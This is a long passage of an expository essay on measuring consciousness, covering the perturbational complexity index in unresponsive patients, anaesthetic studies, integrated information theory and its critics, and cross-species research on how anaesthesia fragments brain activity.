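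They then applied the cutoff to patients who couldn't communicate. Of 38 minimally conscious patients, 36 scored above it, a sensitivity of 94.7 per cent. Of 43 patients in a vegetative state, 13 showed no significant response to the pulse, 21 showed a simple one, and 9 scored as high as conscious people.

In *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020) repeated the test in Moscow with the same cutoff of 0.31. Eleven of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 vegetative ones scored above it. The people who analysed the recordings didn't know the diagnoses. Across the two studies, 13 of 54 vegetative patients (24 per cent) scored above the cutoff. Bodien and colleagues detected a hidden response to commands in a similar proportion of patients, 25 per cent overall and 20 per cent of those in a coma or vegetative state.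 But these were different patients, and nobody has shown that the two methods identify the same people.

The sensitivity figure is fairly reliable, because minimally conscious patients show some outward sign of awareness. We have no comparable figure for how often PCI wrongly classes an unconscious patient as conscious. The 9 and 4 vegetative patients with high scores may have been conscious but unable to show it, or the test may have misclassified them. Their later progress gives only a hint. Sinitsyn and colleagues could follow up only three of their four patients for six months. One became minimally conscious, and two did not improve.

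The score also depends on where the pulse is aimed. Damaged cortex may not respond, so researchers try several places and keep the highest score. In the 2016 study about 71 per cent of patients had pulses in at least three places. In Moscow half had them in only one, because of injuries or fatigue, so some of those scores may be too low. In 2013 awake healthy people scored well above anaesthetised ones, but the scores of minimally conscious patients covered the range in between. Their lowest score was 0.32, and the highest in the vegetative group was 0.31.

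### Did ketamine preserve consciousness or just the score?

In 2015, Simone Sarasso and colleagues tested PCI on fifteen volunteers who received propofol, xenon or ketamine, five for each drug, until they stopped responding. Those given propofol or xenon scored low and remembered no experience afterwards. Those given ketamine kept scores above 0.31, in the range for wakefulness, and later described vivid dreams.

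If PCI simply measured responsiveness, all fifteen should have scored low. The comparison between xenon and ketamine is especially useful because both block NMDA receptors. The score went with what people reported and not with this shared molecular effect, as one would expect if dynamical organisation is what matters. (Xenon acts on other molecules too, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

Everyone who reported dreams had taken ketamine, and everyone who reported nothing had taken something else. Berjaga-Buisan, Monti and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamics of consciousness*, note that in such data the state of consciousness is not independent of the drug. Ketamine might raise PCI for reasons unrelated to consciousness. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same drug and comparing PCI when they dream with PCI when they don't.

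In *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures*, Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues (2025) sedated 20 volunteers with propofol so deeply that only a loud call combined with a hard squeeze of the shoulder muscle could rouse them. They recorded responses to magnetic pulses and then a minute of ordinary EEG, woke each volunteer up to three times, and asked what they had experienced. Of the 52 awakenings, 24 produced a report of experience, such as being part of a wolf pack, 5 produced a report of no experience, and 23 produced nothing usable.

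The researchers used a newer version of PCI with a different scale. It fell from an average of 54 awake to 22 under sedation, so it clearly detected the drug's effect. But within sedation it averaged about 22 before reports of experience and 27 before reports of none. This difference was opposite to the expected direction and not statistically significant. The complexity of the ordinary EEG didn't distinguish experience from its absence either.

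Five reports of no experience are far too few to show that the score cannot detect dreams. The pulses also took several minutes and ended a minute before the awakening, and a dream may be shorter than that. Still, most of the usable reports described some experience, although the scores were similar to those from states that researchers usually call unconscious. Bajwa and colleagues conclude that people should stop calling a state unconscious merely because its complexity is low. *Cognitive Processing and EEG Complexity*, a 2026 review, describes similar results from sleep, where a later experiment found no difference in EEG complexity between awakenings with and without dreams in the same sleep stage.

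This also casts some doubt on the groups that researchers used to set the cutoff. They counted people under propofol as unconscious because those people remembered nothing, but propofol impairs memory. *Dreaming during anaesthesia* (Sikka, Hu and Heifets, 2026), a review of 157 studies, reports that the share of volunteers who recalled dreaming under propofol ranged from 0 to 77 per cent. Doses differ, and some of the volunteers who reported nothing surely had experienced nothing. But a high PCI is stronger evidence of consciousness than a low PCI is of unconsciousness.

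### Silent neurons in rats

Experiments on rats give some idea of why the echo dies out. In *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* (2021), Arena, Comolatti and colleagues recorded cortical activity in 12 rats through small screws touching the membrane over the cortex. Every ten seconds, they sent a one-millisecond current through a wire in the motor cortex. The response was complex when the rats were awake and far simpler under propofol or sevoflurane. Under ketamine, some measurements changed as they did under the other drugs, but others did not.

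In the anaesthetised rats, fast electrical activity dropped shortly after the pulse, which the researchers take as a sign that neurons had briefly stopped firing. The response stopped being consistent from one pulse to the next only after this drop. This is probably because neurons that have just been active fall silent, so they can't pass on an effect that would otherwise have travelled further and come back. The score also depended on the strength and position of the stimulation, so even in a rat it isn't a property of the brain alone.

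### Complexity without a pulse

Magnetic stimulation needs expensive equipment and considerable skill, so a plain EEG would be much easier for hospitals. In *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025) began with a computer model of 84 brain regions, linked according to a scan of a healthy person's nerve fibres. One setting controlled how strongly the regions affected one another.

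When the links were weak, the regions acted independently, and when they were strong, most regions locked into the same steady pattern. At intermediate strengths, bursts of shared activity came and went in changing combinations, and a simulated pulse produced a complex response only in this range. Even without a pulse, the model kept switching between patterns of coordination there, a property the researchers call fluidity. So a brain's spontaneous activity might predict its PCI.

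They tested this on recordings from the fifteen volunteers given propofol, xenon or ketamine. Fluidity separated wakefulness from anaesthesia in everyone who had propofol or xenon. Ketamine gave inconsistent results, and one volunteer's fluidity was higher under the drug than awake. A simpler measure, the compressibility of the EEG, separated the two states in all five people on propofol, but did so clearly in only three of the five on xenon.

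Berjaga-Buisan and colleagues used an idea from physics. If a system is in equilibrium, like a cup of tea at room temperature, its spontaneous fluctuations are enough to predict how it will respond to a small push. Living brains are never in equilibrium, but some depart from this rule more than others. They used spontaneous activity to estimate this departure and found that it rose and fell with PCI in eight mice, in patients with brain injuries and in fifteen healthy volunteers.

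The healthy group again consisted of five people each on propofol, xenon and ketamine, apparently the same fifteen. Agreement among several methods is weaker evidence when it comes from one small set of recordings. The methods need to be tested on new people, ideally with the cutoffs fixed in advance.

### Noise, chips and cells in a dish

A string of coin tosses hardly compresses, so an EEG full of random muscle activity can look more complex than a clean one. PCI largely avoids this problem by averaging over many pulses, but measures of spontaneous activity rely on careful cleaning of the data. Neural complexity, by contrast, gives independent coin tosses a score of zero. "Complexity" therefore refers to rather different quantities, and a result for one needn't hold for another.

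The scores also change for reasons that have little to do with being conscious. When Bajwa's volunteers closed their eyes while awake, the average complexity of their EEG fell from 0.325 to 0.309, almost a third of the way to the 0.274 measured under deep propofol sedation.

A high score also wouldn't show that something other than a brain was conscious. Many computers contain a circuit that produces random-looking numbers strictly determined by a starting value. A slight change to that value soon changes the output everywhere, in a repeatable pattern that a zip program can't shorten. Such a circuit could score high on a version of PCI, but nobody thinks it has experiences. Varley, Sporns and colleagues (2020) make a similar point in *Differential effects of propofol and ketamine on critical brain dynamics* about another proposed sign of consciousness, activity balanced between order and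 disorder. Researchers have found such activity in neurons grown in a dish, so it can't be sufficient for consciousness.

PCI has proved useful as a measure of whether a *human brain* is in a condition that usually accompanies consciousness. It supports the necessity claim, because complexity falls when consciousness seems to be lost, but like other disruption tests it can't establish the sufficiency claim. Applying it to a machine would require a theory of why complexity matters for consciousness.

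### Integrated information theory

Tononi went on to develop such a theory, called integrated information theory (IIT). It starts from features that he thinks every experience has. An experience exists for the one who has it, is specific, is unified, and has definite borders. The theory then describes, in terms of cause and effect, what a physical system must be like to have corresponding features. Its central quantity, Φ (phi), measures how much a system's parts together determine about its past and future states, beyond what they determine separately.

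A simplified calculation shows the idea. Let two switches, A and B, copy each other at every step, so if A is on and B is off now, A will be off and B on next. To test how unified they are, cut the influence of A on B by giving B a coin toss instead. The chance of the state that actually follows drops from 1 to 1/2, and the loss is

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{1/2} = 1\ \text{bit}.$$

Cutting the influence of B on A causes the same loss. Now suppose that B copies A, but A copies only an outside signal. Cutting the influence of B on A then causes no loss, because B has no influence on A. Φ is the loss from the *least* damaging cut, so it is 1 for the pair that copy each other and 0 for the one-way pair. The full theory covers causes as well as effects and includes every combination of parts, and its formulas have changed several times.

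The theory implies that a network in which signals only move forward has zero Φ and is not conscious, whatever it can do. It also implies that when systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious, and this determines the borders of a mind. In most people that system would be a large part of the cortex and thalamus.

The number of possible states doubles with every added unit, so nobody can calculate Φ for a real brain. Researchers designed PCI as a rough substitute, but its success with patients is weak evidence for IIT in particular, because other theories also predict that a conscious brain will respond in a complex way.

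IIT unusually combines a form of the sufficiency claim with a rejection of computational functionalism. Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, explains why Tononi and Koch think a computer simulating a brain would lack its consciousness. A transistor's next state depends on only a few other transistors, so the hardware breaks up into many tiny systems with very low Φ, whatever program it runs. The simulated neurons may influence one another in the program, but only physical causes count towards Φ. A silicon chip whose physical parts acted on one another as neurons do could still have high Φ and be conscious.

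Shanahan objects with a variation on Chalmers's neuron replacement, in which tiny robots secretly enter Tononi's brain and move the work of his neurons, one at a time, to an outside computer. They move the connections as well, because IIT ties consciousness to physical feedback loops, which would otherwise remain. The result, "Twin Tononi", behaves exactly like the original. He defends IIT and insists that he is conscious, though IIT implies that he isn't. When someone shows him a scan of his empty head, he has to give up either his claim to be conscious or his theory, and Shanahan expects him to give up the theory.

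The harder part of the objection is about how anyone knows they are conscious. The real Tononi doesn't base his claim to be conscious on a measurement of his Φ. He and his twin reach that claim by the same reasoning, which doesn't involve Φ, so it is hard to see why the real Tononi's confidence should count for more. A defender can answer that his claim is true because he has the experience, whatever caused him to make it. That is consistent, but it means that a person's reports would be the same without the experience.

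### The unfolding argument

In 2019 Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger, Kathryn Hess and Michael Herzog turned this worry into a general argument against theories like IIT. It depends on a mathematical fact about networks with feedback. Suppose a network's state $s$ at each step depends on its previous state and its input $x$, so that $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, x_t)$. After three steps it is in the state

$$s_3 = f\big(f(f(s_0, x_0), x_1), x_2\big).$$

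A network with feedback might use the same parts three times to produce an output. Three copies of those parts, each passing its result to the next, could produce the same output. This unfolded network gives the same outputs for the same inputs but has no feedback, because each copy works only once and receives nothing from later copies. Unfolding a minute of brain activity in one-millisecond steps would take 60,000 copies of the brain, but the argument requires only that unfolding be possible in principle.

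IIT implies that the original is conscious and the unfolded version isn't. But scientists test theories of consciousness against what people report or do, and the two systems report and do exactly the same things, so no such experiment could show that IIT was right about the difference. Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is false if consciousness depends on what a system does, and scientifically untestable if it doesn't.

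Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun replied that reports are evidence of experience, not experience itself. Researchers can study people, whose reports they have good reason to trust, and find out which physical structures go with which experiences. They can then extend the best theory to cases where reports don't help, as astronomers apply physics to the inside of a star.

Another reply is that the argument would also rule out most of IIT's competitors, including many functionalist theories. An enormous table listing the right response to every possible history of inputs would also match a person's behaviour. If, as far as science is concerned, two systems with the same behaviour can never differ in consciousness, then a theory of consciousness may not refer to anything inside the head.

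IIT remains viable as a theory about human brains, because no patient has an unfolded brain and researchers can study damage to feedback. For machines, the objection still mostly holds. Astronomers can check their physics against the light and neutrinos a star emits, but a brain simulation's output would be the same whether or not it were conscious.

### A contest between two theories

IIT does make predictions about ordinary brains. Its main rival in recent experiments is global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely enough for many processes to use. The front of the cortex has an important role in this theory. Supporters of the two theories agreed in advance which results would count against each, and the Cogitate Consortium, which included researchers committed to neither, ran the experiments.

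The results appeared in *Nature* in April 2025. The consortium showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each, and recorded their brain activity with functional MRI, magnetic sensors or electrodes inside the skull. IIT's supporters had predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible. Activity there did last about as long as the image, but the consortium didn't find the sustained synchrony. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity in the front of the brain when the image appeared and another when it vanished. The second burst was mostly absent, and the front of the brain carried only some of the information people were conscious of.

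Each theory made a prediction that failed, though its supporters can say that the prediction wasn't central. The missing synchrony is a problem for IIT because integration is the core of the theory, but nobody measured Φ, and the electrodes covered only parts of the cortex. The participants were awake throughout, so the experiment tells us much more about how the brain represents what people are conscious of than about what makes them conscious at all. Since both theories explain consciousness by organisation, even a clear winner would not have shown whether living neurons are necessary.

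### Playing back a brain

In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) describe a thought experiment that separates the pattern of activity in a brain from the causes that produce it, which the experiments so far have not done. A woman sees a green light and presses a button to say so, while a machine records every spike of every neuron in her brain.

In the first step, the machine plays the recording back. An electrode in each neuron forces its voltage to follow the recording exactly and overrides every other influence. The neurons fire as they did before and her finger presses the button, but no neuron makes another one fire. In the second step, light-sensitive proteins block every synapse. The firing doesn't change, because the synapses already had no effect on it. In the third step, surgeons cut out the visual cortex, keep it alive and move it away from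 the rest of the brain, while the playback continues in both parts. They could go on cutting until the neurons were scattered across the world, each still firing on time.

Anyone who thinks that experience consists in neurons firing in the right pattern has no obvious step at which to deny that she sees green, and ends up accepting that a brain in billions of separate pieces is conscious. Theories that identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field allow the answer to change at the third step, since moving the tissue changes the field. IIT implies that she doesn't see green even at the first step, because the neurons no longer affect one another, although the synapses are all in place, and so there is no integrated information. On Searle's view, the answer depends on which causal powers of the brain matter, which he didn't specify.

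Gidon and colleagues think functionalist theories don't clearly rule out a conscious replay. That is true of some, but not of Chalmers's version. He defines functional organisation to include what each part *would* do if the others were in different states. During the playback, a neuron would do the same thing whatever its neighbours did, and the woman would press the button even if someone swapped the green light for a red one. Her brain is therefore no longer a functional isomorph of the one in the recording.

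The playback almost reverses Chalmers's thought experiment, which replaces the neurons but keeps the causal links between them. Gidon and colleagues remove those links and keep the neurons and, at least in the first two steps, their firing. If she stops seeing green at the first step, living tissue with all its usual activity isn't enough, which would strongly support the necessity claim. One objection is that a heart would still pump blood if a machine drove each of its cells, and perhaps experience, like pumping, depends only on the activity. But the parts of the heart have to push on the blood together, and it isn't clear what the separately driven neurons would be doing together.

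The measures described above would give contradictory results for her. Neural complexity and the scores from spontaneous EEG depend only on the activity, so they would be as high as when she was awake. PCI would be zero, because the electrodes would cancel the effect of the magnetic pulse.

Gidon and colleagues suggest that implants for blind people might offer a partial test of whether experience requires neurons to affect one another. Electrodes in the visual cortex can already make a blind person see spots of light. If experience does require this interaction, adding electrodes should improve vision only up to a point. Past that point, the device would control so many cells that they could no longer interact, and the experience should weaken. But those cells would still send the usual signals to the rest of the brain, including the parts that control speech, so the patient might go on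 describing the view even if the experience had weakened.

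## 2006 to 2026: What anaesthesia does to a brain whose matter stays the same

In the playback thought experiment, a machine stops a woman's neurons from affecting one another while all of them keep firing. Anaesthetics seem to do a milder version of this to real patients, but early brain scans suggested a simpler explanation, that consciousness fades as the brain's overall activity falls and is lost when there is too little of it. In 1995 Michael Alkire and colleagues found that propofol reduced glucose use across volunteers' whole brains by about 55 per cent.

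Ketamine never fitted that account, because it makes people unresponsive without a comparable drop. The sensory areas of the cortex didn't fit it either, because they keep responding to sights and sounds under most anaesthetics. In 2006 Olga Imas, Anthony Hudetz and colleagues flashed lights at rats breathing increasing concentrations of isoflurane. As the dose rose, activity at the back of the cortex, where vision begins, became less coordinated with activity at the front. Coordination between neighbouring areas at the front hardly changed. In 2013 another team found that drugs with different molecular targets, including ketamine, all disrupt communication between the front and back of the human brain (Cossins, *A Common Path to Unconsciousness*). Since then, most researchers have studied how anaesthetics change the way parts of the brain affect one another.

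### A neuron that comes apart

The effect may begin inside single cells. The largest neurons of the cortex have their cell bodies deep in the cortex and a long branch, the apical dendrite, that reaches almost to its surface. Sensory signals arrive mostly near the cell body, while much of the feedback from other cortical areas arrives at the top of the dendrite. These cells can therefore combine sensory input with information about activity elsewhere in the cortex.

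In 2020 Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum, one of the inventors of the playback experiment, tested this connection in mice. They made the upper branches sensitive to light, shone a light on them and recorded from the cell bodies. In awake mice the cell bodies fired strongly. Each of three anaesthetics uncoupled the upper branches from the cell bodies, so the light had almost no effect on the cell bodies' firing.

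Suzuki and Larkum produced the same uncoupling without an anaesthetic, by blocking certain receptors for glutamate and acetylcholine or by silencing a part of the thalamus that exchanges signals with the cortex. This may be one reason the cortex needs the brainstem and thalamus, which help keep those receptors active.

The result explains how a drug could spare signals arriving from the senses and block those returning from elsewhere in the cortex. But it doesn't show that uncoupling ends experience. The light was an artificial stimulus, and the animals were mice. Human neurons have longer dendrites, which are already more electrically isolated from the cell body, so the effect in humans could be larger or smaller.

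If it does hold in people, describing the brain's organisation takes more detail than a wiring map provides, because the drug changes how each cell combines its inputs and the map doesn't show that.

### Three drugs and a loss of stability

Propofol strengthens inhibition, and ketamine blocks a receptor for excitation. Dexmedetomidine, a sedative, acts on receptors for noradrenaline. A group at MIT asked whether the three drugs nevertheless affect a whole population of cortical neurons in the same way.

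They measured stability, which is how quickly activity returns to its usual course after a disturbance. In the simplest case a disturbance $d$ shrinks as

$$d(t) = d(0)\,e^{-\lambda t},$$

and a smaller $\lambda$ means a less stable system. If $\lambda$ is 10 per second, the disturbance falls to a tenth of its size in 0.23 seconds. If $\lambda$ drops to 5, this takes 0.46 seconds, and at zero the disturbance never dies away. Real cortical activity has many such rates at once, so the group estimated them by fitting equations to recordings from electrodes inside the cortex.

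*Similar destabilization of neural dynamics under different general anesthetics* reports that all three drugs made neural activity less stable. The cortex also took longer to recover from sensory stimuli, as the equations predict. In *Three anesthesia drugs all have the same effect in the brain*, Trafton describes the change as a disrupted balance between stability and excitability. A brain has to be excitable enough to react to the world, but also stable enough to settle before the next stimulus.

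In an earlier study of propofol in macaques, the MIT group found that increasing inhibition in simulated networks made them less stable, though one might expect it to calm them. Slower recovery is also consistent with the low complexity scores from magnetic pulses, because one large, slow wave is very simple and takes a long time to settle.

In related work, MIT's *Different anesthetics, same result* reports that different drugs shifted the timing of brain waves in the same way, though in only two animals. Together, these experiments make it unlikely that the drugs' common effect depends on one receptor. The group also found that stability followed moment-to-moment fluctuations in consciousness, but it had to infer the animals' consciousness from their behaviour. People often have vivid dreams under ketamine, so if ketamine affects stability as propofol does, loss of stability may accompany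 disconnection from the world, whether or not experience continues.

### Integration in four mammals

In January 2026 a team led by Andrea Luppi published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* comparing information integration in humans, macaques, marmosets and mice. This quantity is related to Tononi's Φ, but researchers can calculate it from brain scans.

Integration broke down under every anaesthetic they examined, in all four species. The brain's activity also became harder to control, in the engineer's sense that it takes more effort to push the system from one state into another. The breakdown was greatest in regions where cells make more parvalbumin, a protein found in certain fast inhibitory neurons. To test whether this was more than a correlation, the team built computer models that combined each species' wiring with its pattern of gene activity. (Only three species had suitable models,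 since the marmoset wasn't among them.)

*Brain network integration dynamics are associated with loss and recovery of consciousness* reports that sevoflurane caused a related change in people, making their brain networks less complex during more integrated periods, and that the change disappeared when they woke. Comparing the same people anaesthetised and awake is better than comparing patients with healthy volunteers, whose brains may differ in many other ways.

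### From people to roundworms

Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues (2025) also tried a much broader search in *Comprehensive profiling of anaesthetised brain dynamics across phylogeny*. They calculated 6,958 properties of the activity in each brain region, or in each neuron in the worm, whereas most researchers pick a few properties that they already suspect are important. They borrowed the formulas from physics, engineering and economics as well as biology. Some measure how often a signal has unusual peaks, and others how well its past predicts its future.

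| Species | Animals | Drugs | How activity was recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 15 | Sevoflurane | Functional MRI |
| Macaque | 5, and 2 more with electrodes in the thalamus | Sevoflurane, propofol, ketamine | Functional MRI |
| Marmoset | 4 | Isoflurane, sevoflurane, propofol | Functional MRI |
| Mouse | 43 | Halothane, or isoflurane with medetomidine | Functional MRI |
| Roundworm | 10 | Isoflurane | Calcium imaging of single neurons |

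The version published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026 added zebrafish. Cockerill (2026) explains in *Your Brain Under Anesthesia Behaves Surprisingly Like a Worm's, Scientists Discover* that the zebrafish and worms were genetically modified so that their neurons light up as calcium enters them. Functional MRI measures neural activity less directly, by tracking changes in blood flow. The six species represent about 700 million years of separate evolution.

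In the five-species analysis, Luppi and colleagues made 14 comparisons between waking and anaesthesia and kept only the properties that moved in the same direction every time. A property that moved at random would pass with a probability of

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{14} \approx 0.00012,$$

so fewer than one of the 6,958 should have passed by chance. In fact 541 did.

That number needs care because several of the 14 comparisons use the same waking recordings, so they aren't independent, and many of the 541 properties measure nearly the same thing. More than nine tenths of the properties didn't change consistently. But the overall pattern of change was also similar between every pair of species and drugs, with correlations above 0.59, and shared recordings seem unlikely to explain that similarity between a mouse and a worm.

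Most notably, each region's activity became less predictive of its own activity a few seconds later, and activity across regions became less synchronised. Luppi and colleagues describe this as isolation in time and space. In a commentary that Cockerill quotes, the anaesthetists George Mashour and Zirui Huang write that "activity becomes temporally and spatially fragmented".

To measure the change over time, the team calculated an intrinsic timescale for each region,

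$$\tau = T \times (r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \dots),$$

where $T$ is the time between scans and $r_k$ is the correlation between the signal and itself $k$ scans later. The sum stops when the correlation reaches zero. If scans are 2 seconds apart and the correlations are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the timescale is 2 seconds. If a drug reduces them to 0.3 and 0.1, it is 0.8 seconds. (These numbers are invented.) On average the timescale fell in every species, and the regions with the longest ones lost most. Part of that last result may be a statistical artefact, because a region that scores high partly by luck will usually score lower the next time.

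### Slower or faster?

Luppi and colleagues found that activity under anaesthesia stays correlated with itself for a shorter time, which at first seems to contradict the MIT group's finding that it does so for longer.

The likely explanation is that the two groups looked at different speeds. Electrodes record changes over thousandths of a second, whereas the scans in Luppi's study were up to 2.4 seconds apart. Suppose that a waking signal has two equal parts, one that fades within about 10 milliseconds and one that lasts about 10 seconds, while an anaesthetised signal has a single part that lasts half a second. If each part fades exponentially, the signal's correlation with itself is:

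| Time between the two measurements | Awake | Anaesthetised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 2 seconds | 0.41 | 0.02 |

Luppi and colleagues suggest that a waking brain uses a wide range of timescales and that anaesthesia narrows that range. The anaesthetised signal would then look slower with electrodes and faster with a scanner. This would reconcile the findings, but nobody has yet shown it by recording both speeds in the same brains.

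### Weaker links are enough to reproduce it

Luppi and colleagues also tried to reproduce the change in a computer model. As in Breyton's model, one number sets the strength of all the links between regions. At 1.8, the model behaved like the brains of awake people. Lowering the number by about 6 per cent, to 1.7, moved all 13 of the properties they wanted to match in the right direction. It also weakened the relationship between how similarly two regions behave and how closely they are synchronised. This relationship also weakens in real brains under anaesthesia, although nobody had adjusted the model to reproduce that effect.

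The model contains no propofol or receptors, so a change in how strongly regions influence one another can account for the direction of these effects, whatever the molecular cause. The model is weaker evidence that this change occurs in patients, because other adjustments to it might also have matched the direction of each effect.

Molecules still affect which regions change most. Across human, macaque and mouse cortex, the pattern of effects partly matched the activity of genes for inhibitory neurons and for receptors involved in waking and sleep. This would be expected if organisation depends on cells and cells depend on their chemistry, and it doesn't favour either side.

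But some effects of anaesthesia differ between species. Under deep anaesthesia the cortex alternates between silence and bursts of activity. *Spatial signatures of anesthesia-induced burst-suppression differ between primates and rodents* reports that this pattern covers the whole neocortex in rats but spares most sensory areas in primates. Detecting an effect can also depend on the scale of the recording. Yokohama City University's *Single-cell resolution functional networks during unconsciousness are segregated into spatially intermixed modules* (2026) reports that networks split into more separate groups during sleep and anaesthesia. The split was visible only in recordings of individual cells, because the groups are mixed together in space and averaging over small patches of cortex hides them.

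### What does a worm lose?

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. It moves, feeds and avoids harmful chemicals, and isoflurane stops these behaviours. Nobody knows whether the worm has any experience for isoflurane to take away.

This makes the shared signature hard to interpret, because it can mark the loss of consciousness only if worms are conscious. If they aren't, it marks something else, most obviously the loss of responsiveness. Luppi and colleagues are careful to describe what all the drugs have in common as a breakdown of responsiveness to the environment. Their method also favours that reading, because they threw out every property that didn't change in all the species, and so would have missed any change that occurs only in brains that can be conscious.

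For other animals, the evidence is always behavioural. Some researchers use the righting reflex, while *A vertebrate model to reveal neural substrates* (Bedell, Meng and colleagues, 2020) used movement in young zebrafish. Some sedatives stopped the fish from swimming but not from reacting to a tap, so the fish counted as sedated rather than anaesthetised, regardless of what, if anything, they felt.

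Ketamine again gives a reason for doubt. It was one of the drugs that produced the signature in macaques, and it often makes people dream. If it makes monkeys dream too, the signature is present in brains that are having experiences.

A better test would compare people who did and didn't dream under the same drug, as Bajwa's study did for measures of complexity. Apparently nobody has made that comparison for Luppi's 541 properties.

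So we can learn a good deal about anaesthesia from the worm result, but little about consciousness. Every nervous system may need coordination across time and space to deal with its surroundings. Consciousness may need this coordination too, but it probably also needs something more specific.

### Waking a monkey while the drug still flows

A patient who wakes from anaesthesia usually has less of the drug in the brain than before, so waking could depend on the change in brain activity or simply on the drug leaving. Tasserie and colleagues separated these two possibilities by stimulating the thalamus of macaques during a continuous infusion of propofol.

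Electrical stimulation of the central thalamus roused the anaesthetised monkeys, and they went under again when it stopped. The stimulation also restored activity at the front and sides of the cortex. It brought back the widespread cortical response to a break in a familiar sequence of sounds, which had disappeared under anaesthesia. The same amount of stimulation in the nearby ventrolateral thalamus didn't wake the monkeys, so stimulating just any part of the thalamus isn't enough.

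Luppi's team used scans from two of these monkeys in both of their studies. In the four-mammal study, stimulation restored integration and made the brain's activity easier to control. EARA, the European Animal Research Association, describes the resulting brain signals as consistent with a return to wakefulness. In the broader search, the 541 properties also returned towards their waking values. The search partly selected for this result, because the 14 comparisons that a property had to pass included those with stimulation, but it is still surprising that so many properties passed.

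This is among the best evidence anaesthesia has provided for the necessity claim. The animal has the same brain, the same wiring and the same propofol infusion in both conditions, but it is awake in only one. So neither the drug's presence nor any property of the tissue that stays fixed during the infusion is enough to determine whether the animal is awake. The neurons' activity and its coordination do change with the current.

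This result also causes some difficulty for the idea that anaesthetics work by blocking a special process inside cells. If propofol stops that process by binding to microtubules, it should still be bound when the monkey opens its eyes. A supporter could answer that stimulation restarts the process anyway, perhaps by driving the neurons harder, but would then need to explain how.

The evidence from two monkeys is limited, because they couldn't report any experience and an animal can be aroused without being aware of much. Also, as with the patients who had electrodes in the thalamus, the current may work partly by making neurons release transmitters, which would change the chemistry of the cortex along with its activity.

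### Neurons that follow a story

If anaesthesia breaks up communication between brain regions, a single region might still do complicated work. Katlowitz, Cole and colleagues (2026), in *Plasticity and Language in the Anesthetized Human Hippocampus*, found signs of this in patients with severe epilepsy. Surgeons were about to remove each patient's hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that is important for memory. After removing the tissue in front of it, they paused for half an hour while the researchers inserted a probe that could record hundreds of neurons at once. Scientific American's *The brain processes overheard words under anesthesia* reports that there were seven patients, all anaesthetised mainly with propofol.

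In one test the patients heard 300 short tones. Four fifths had the same pitch, and the rest, called oddballs, had a different one. The researchers used a computer to classify each tone from the neurons' firing. In the analysis they sent to the journal's referees, the computer was right 52 to 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy rose over about ten minutes, which suggests that the neurons were coming to respond differently to the oddballs.

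In the other test, four patients heard spoken stories. The firing of their neurons carried information about each word's meaning and part of speech. Neurons also tended to fire more for surprising words. The researchers compared 375 neurons in these patients with 356 in ten awake people who heard the same kind of material, and found much the same pattern.

The effects are small. The average correlation between a neuron's firing and how surprising a word was came to 0.06 under anaesthesia and 0.04 in the awake group. A referee pointed out that the oddball effect was significant in only one of the two patients whose neurons the researchers analysed most closely. Newspapers could easily exaggerate these results into a claim that the brain understands stories while a person is unconscious, and Baylor College of Medicine's *Researchers discover advanced language processing in the unconscious human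 brain* comes close to doing so.

The referees also questioned the words "learning" and "prediction". The slow improvement with the tones might reflect gradual changes in the neurons' responsiveness, so the researchers replaced "learning" in their title with "plasticity". Neighbouring words in a story are related, so a neuron that responds to the present word will carry some information about the next one without predicting anything. Katlowitz and colleagues added a note to the manuscript that their results needn't imply active prediction beyond this use of context, though the published abstract does mention prediction. One referee found it suspicious that upcoming words seemed easier to decode in anaesthetised patients than in awake ones.

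Even on a cautious reading, information about grammar and meaning reached a brain region many steps away from the ears, in people who remembered none of it. If those people experienced nothing, then living neurons can process language to some degree without producing experience, and fairly complex processing in one brain region is not enough for consciousness.

That fits the Baylor researchers' suggestion that consciousness needs coordination across brain regions. But they recorded almost entirely from one region, so they have no direct evidence about coordination. A referee mentioned other recordings from inside the human brain, in which responses in the higher auditory cortex weaken under propofol and in sleep. Perhaps the hippocampus keeps detecting patterns, but the cortical areas that normally use them no longer do.

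It may not happen under every drug. *Septal and Hippocampal Neurons Contribute to Auditory Relay and Fear Conditioning* describes a mouse whose hippocampal responses to noise faded within a minute of an injection of pentobarbital, a barbiturate, and returned over the next 50 minutes. Rats under propofol are more like the patients. According to *Effects of Propofol General Anesthesia on Olfactory Relearning*, a new smell still switches on a gene in their brains that is normally active during learning, but the rats are worse at learning the same smell when they are awake the next day.

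### Patients who answer and patients who dream

The argument from the hippocampus depends on the patients being unconscious. Their anaesthetists kept the readings on an EEG-based monitor within the usual range for surgery, and the patients recalled nothing afterwards, but neither fact proves that they were unconscious.

In the isolated forearm test, a cuff keeps the muscle relaxant out of one hand so that the patient can answer during the operation. In 2017 Robert Sanders and colleagues reported on 260 patients whom anaesthetists had asked to squeeze a hand after inserting the breathing tube. Twelve did so, and five of them squeezed again to say that they were in pain. In a later study by the same research network, 37 of 338 adults aged 18 to 40 responded (11 per cent). Patients who respond usually remember nothing about it.

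A single squeeze might be automatic, like the responses of the hippocampal neurons, but that is much less plausible when someone understands a question about pain and gives the agreed signal. These people were conscious by the standard that doctors apply to unresponsive patients in a scanner.

The EEG doesn't reliably identify patients who can respond under anaesthesia. In another 2017 study, Amy Gaskell and colleagues recorded it in 90 patients during the forearm test. Six responded to command, and three of those six had the combination of slow waves and faster rhythms that many anaesthetists regard as a sign of unconsciousness. None of the standard indices of anaesthetic depth could distinguish the six from the other patients.

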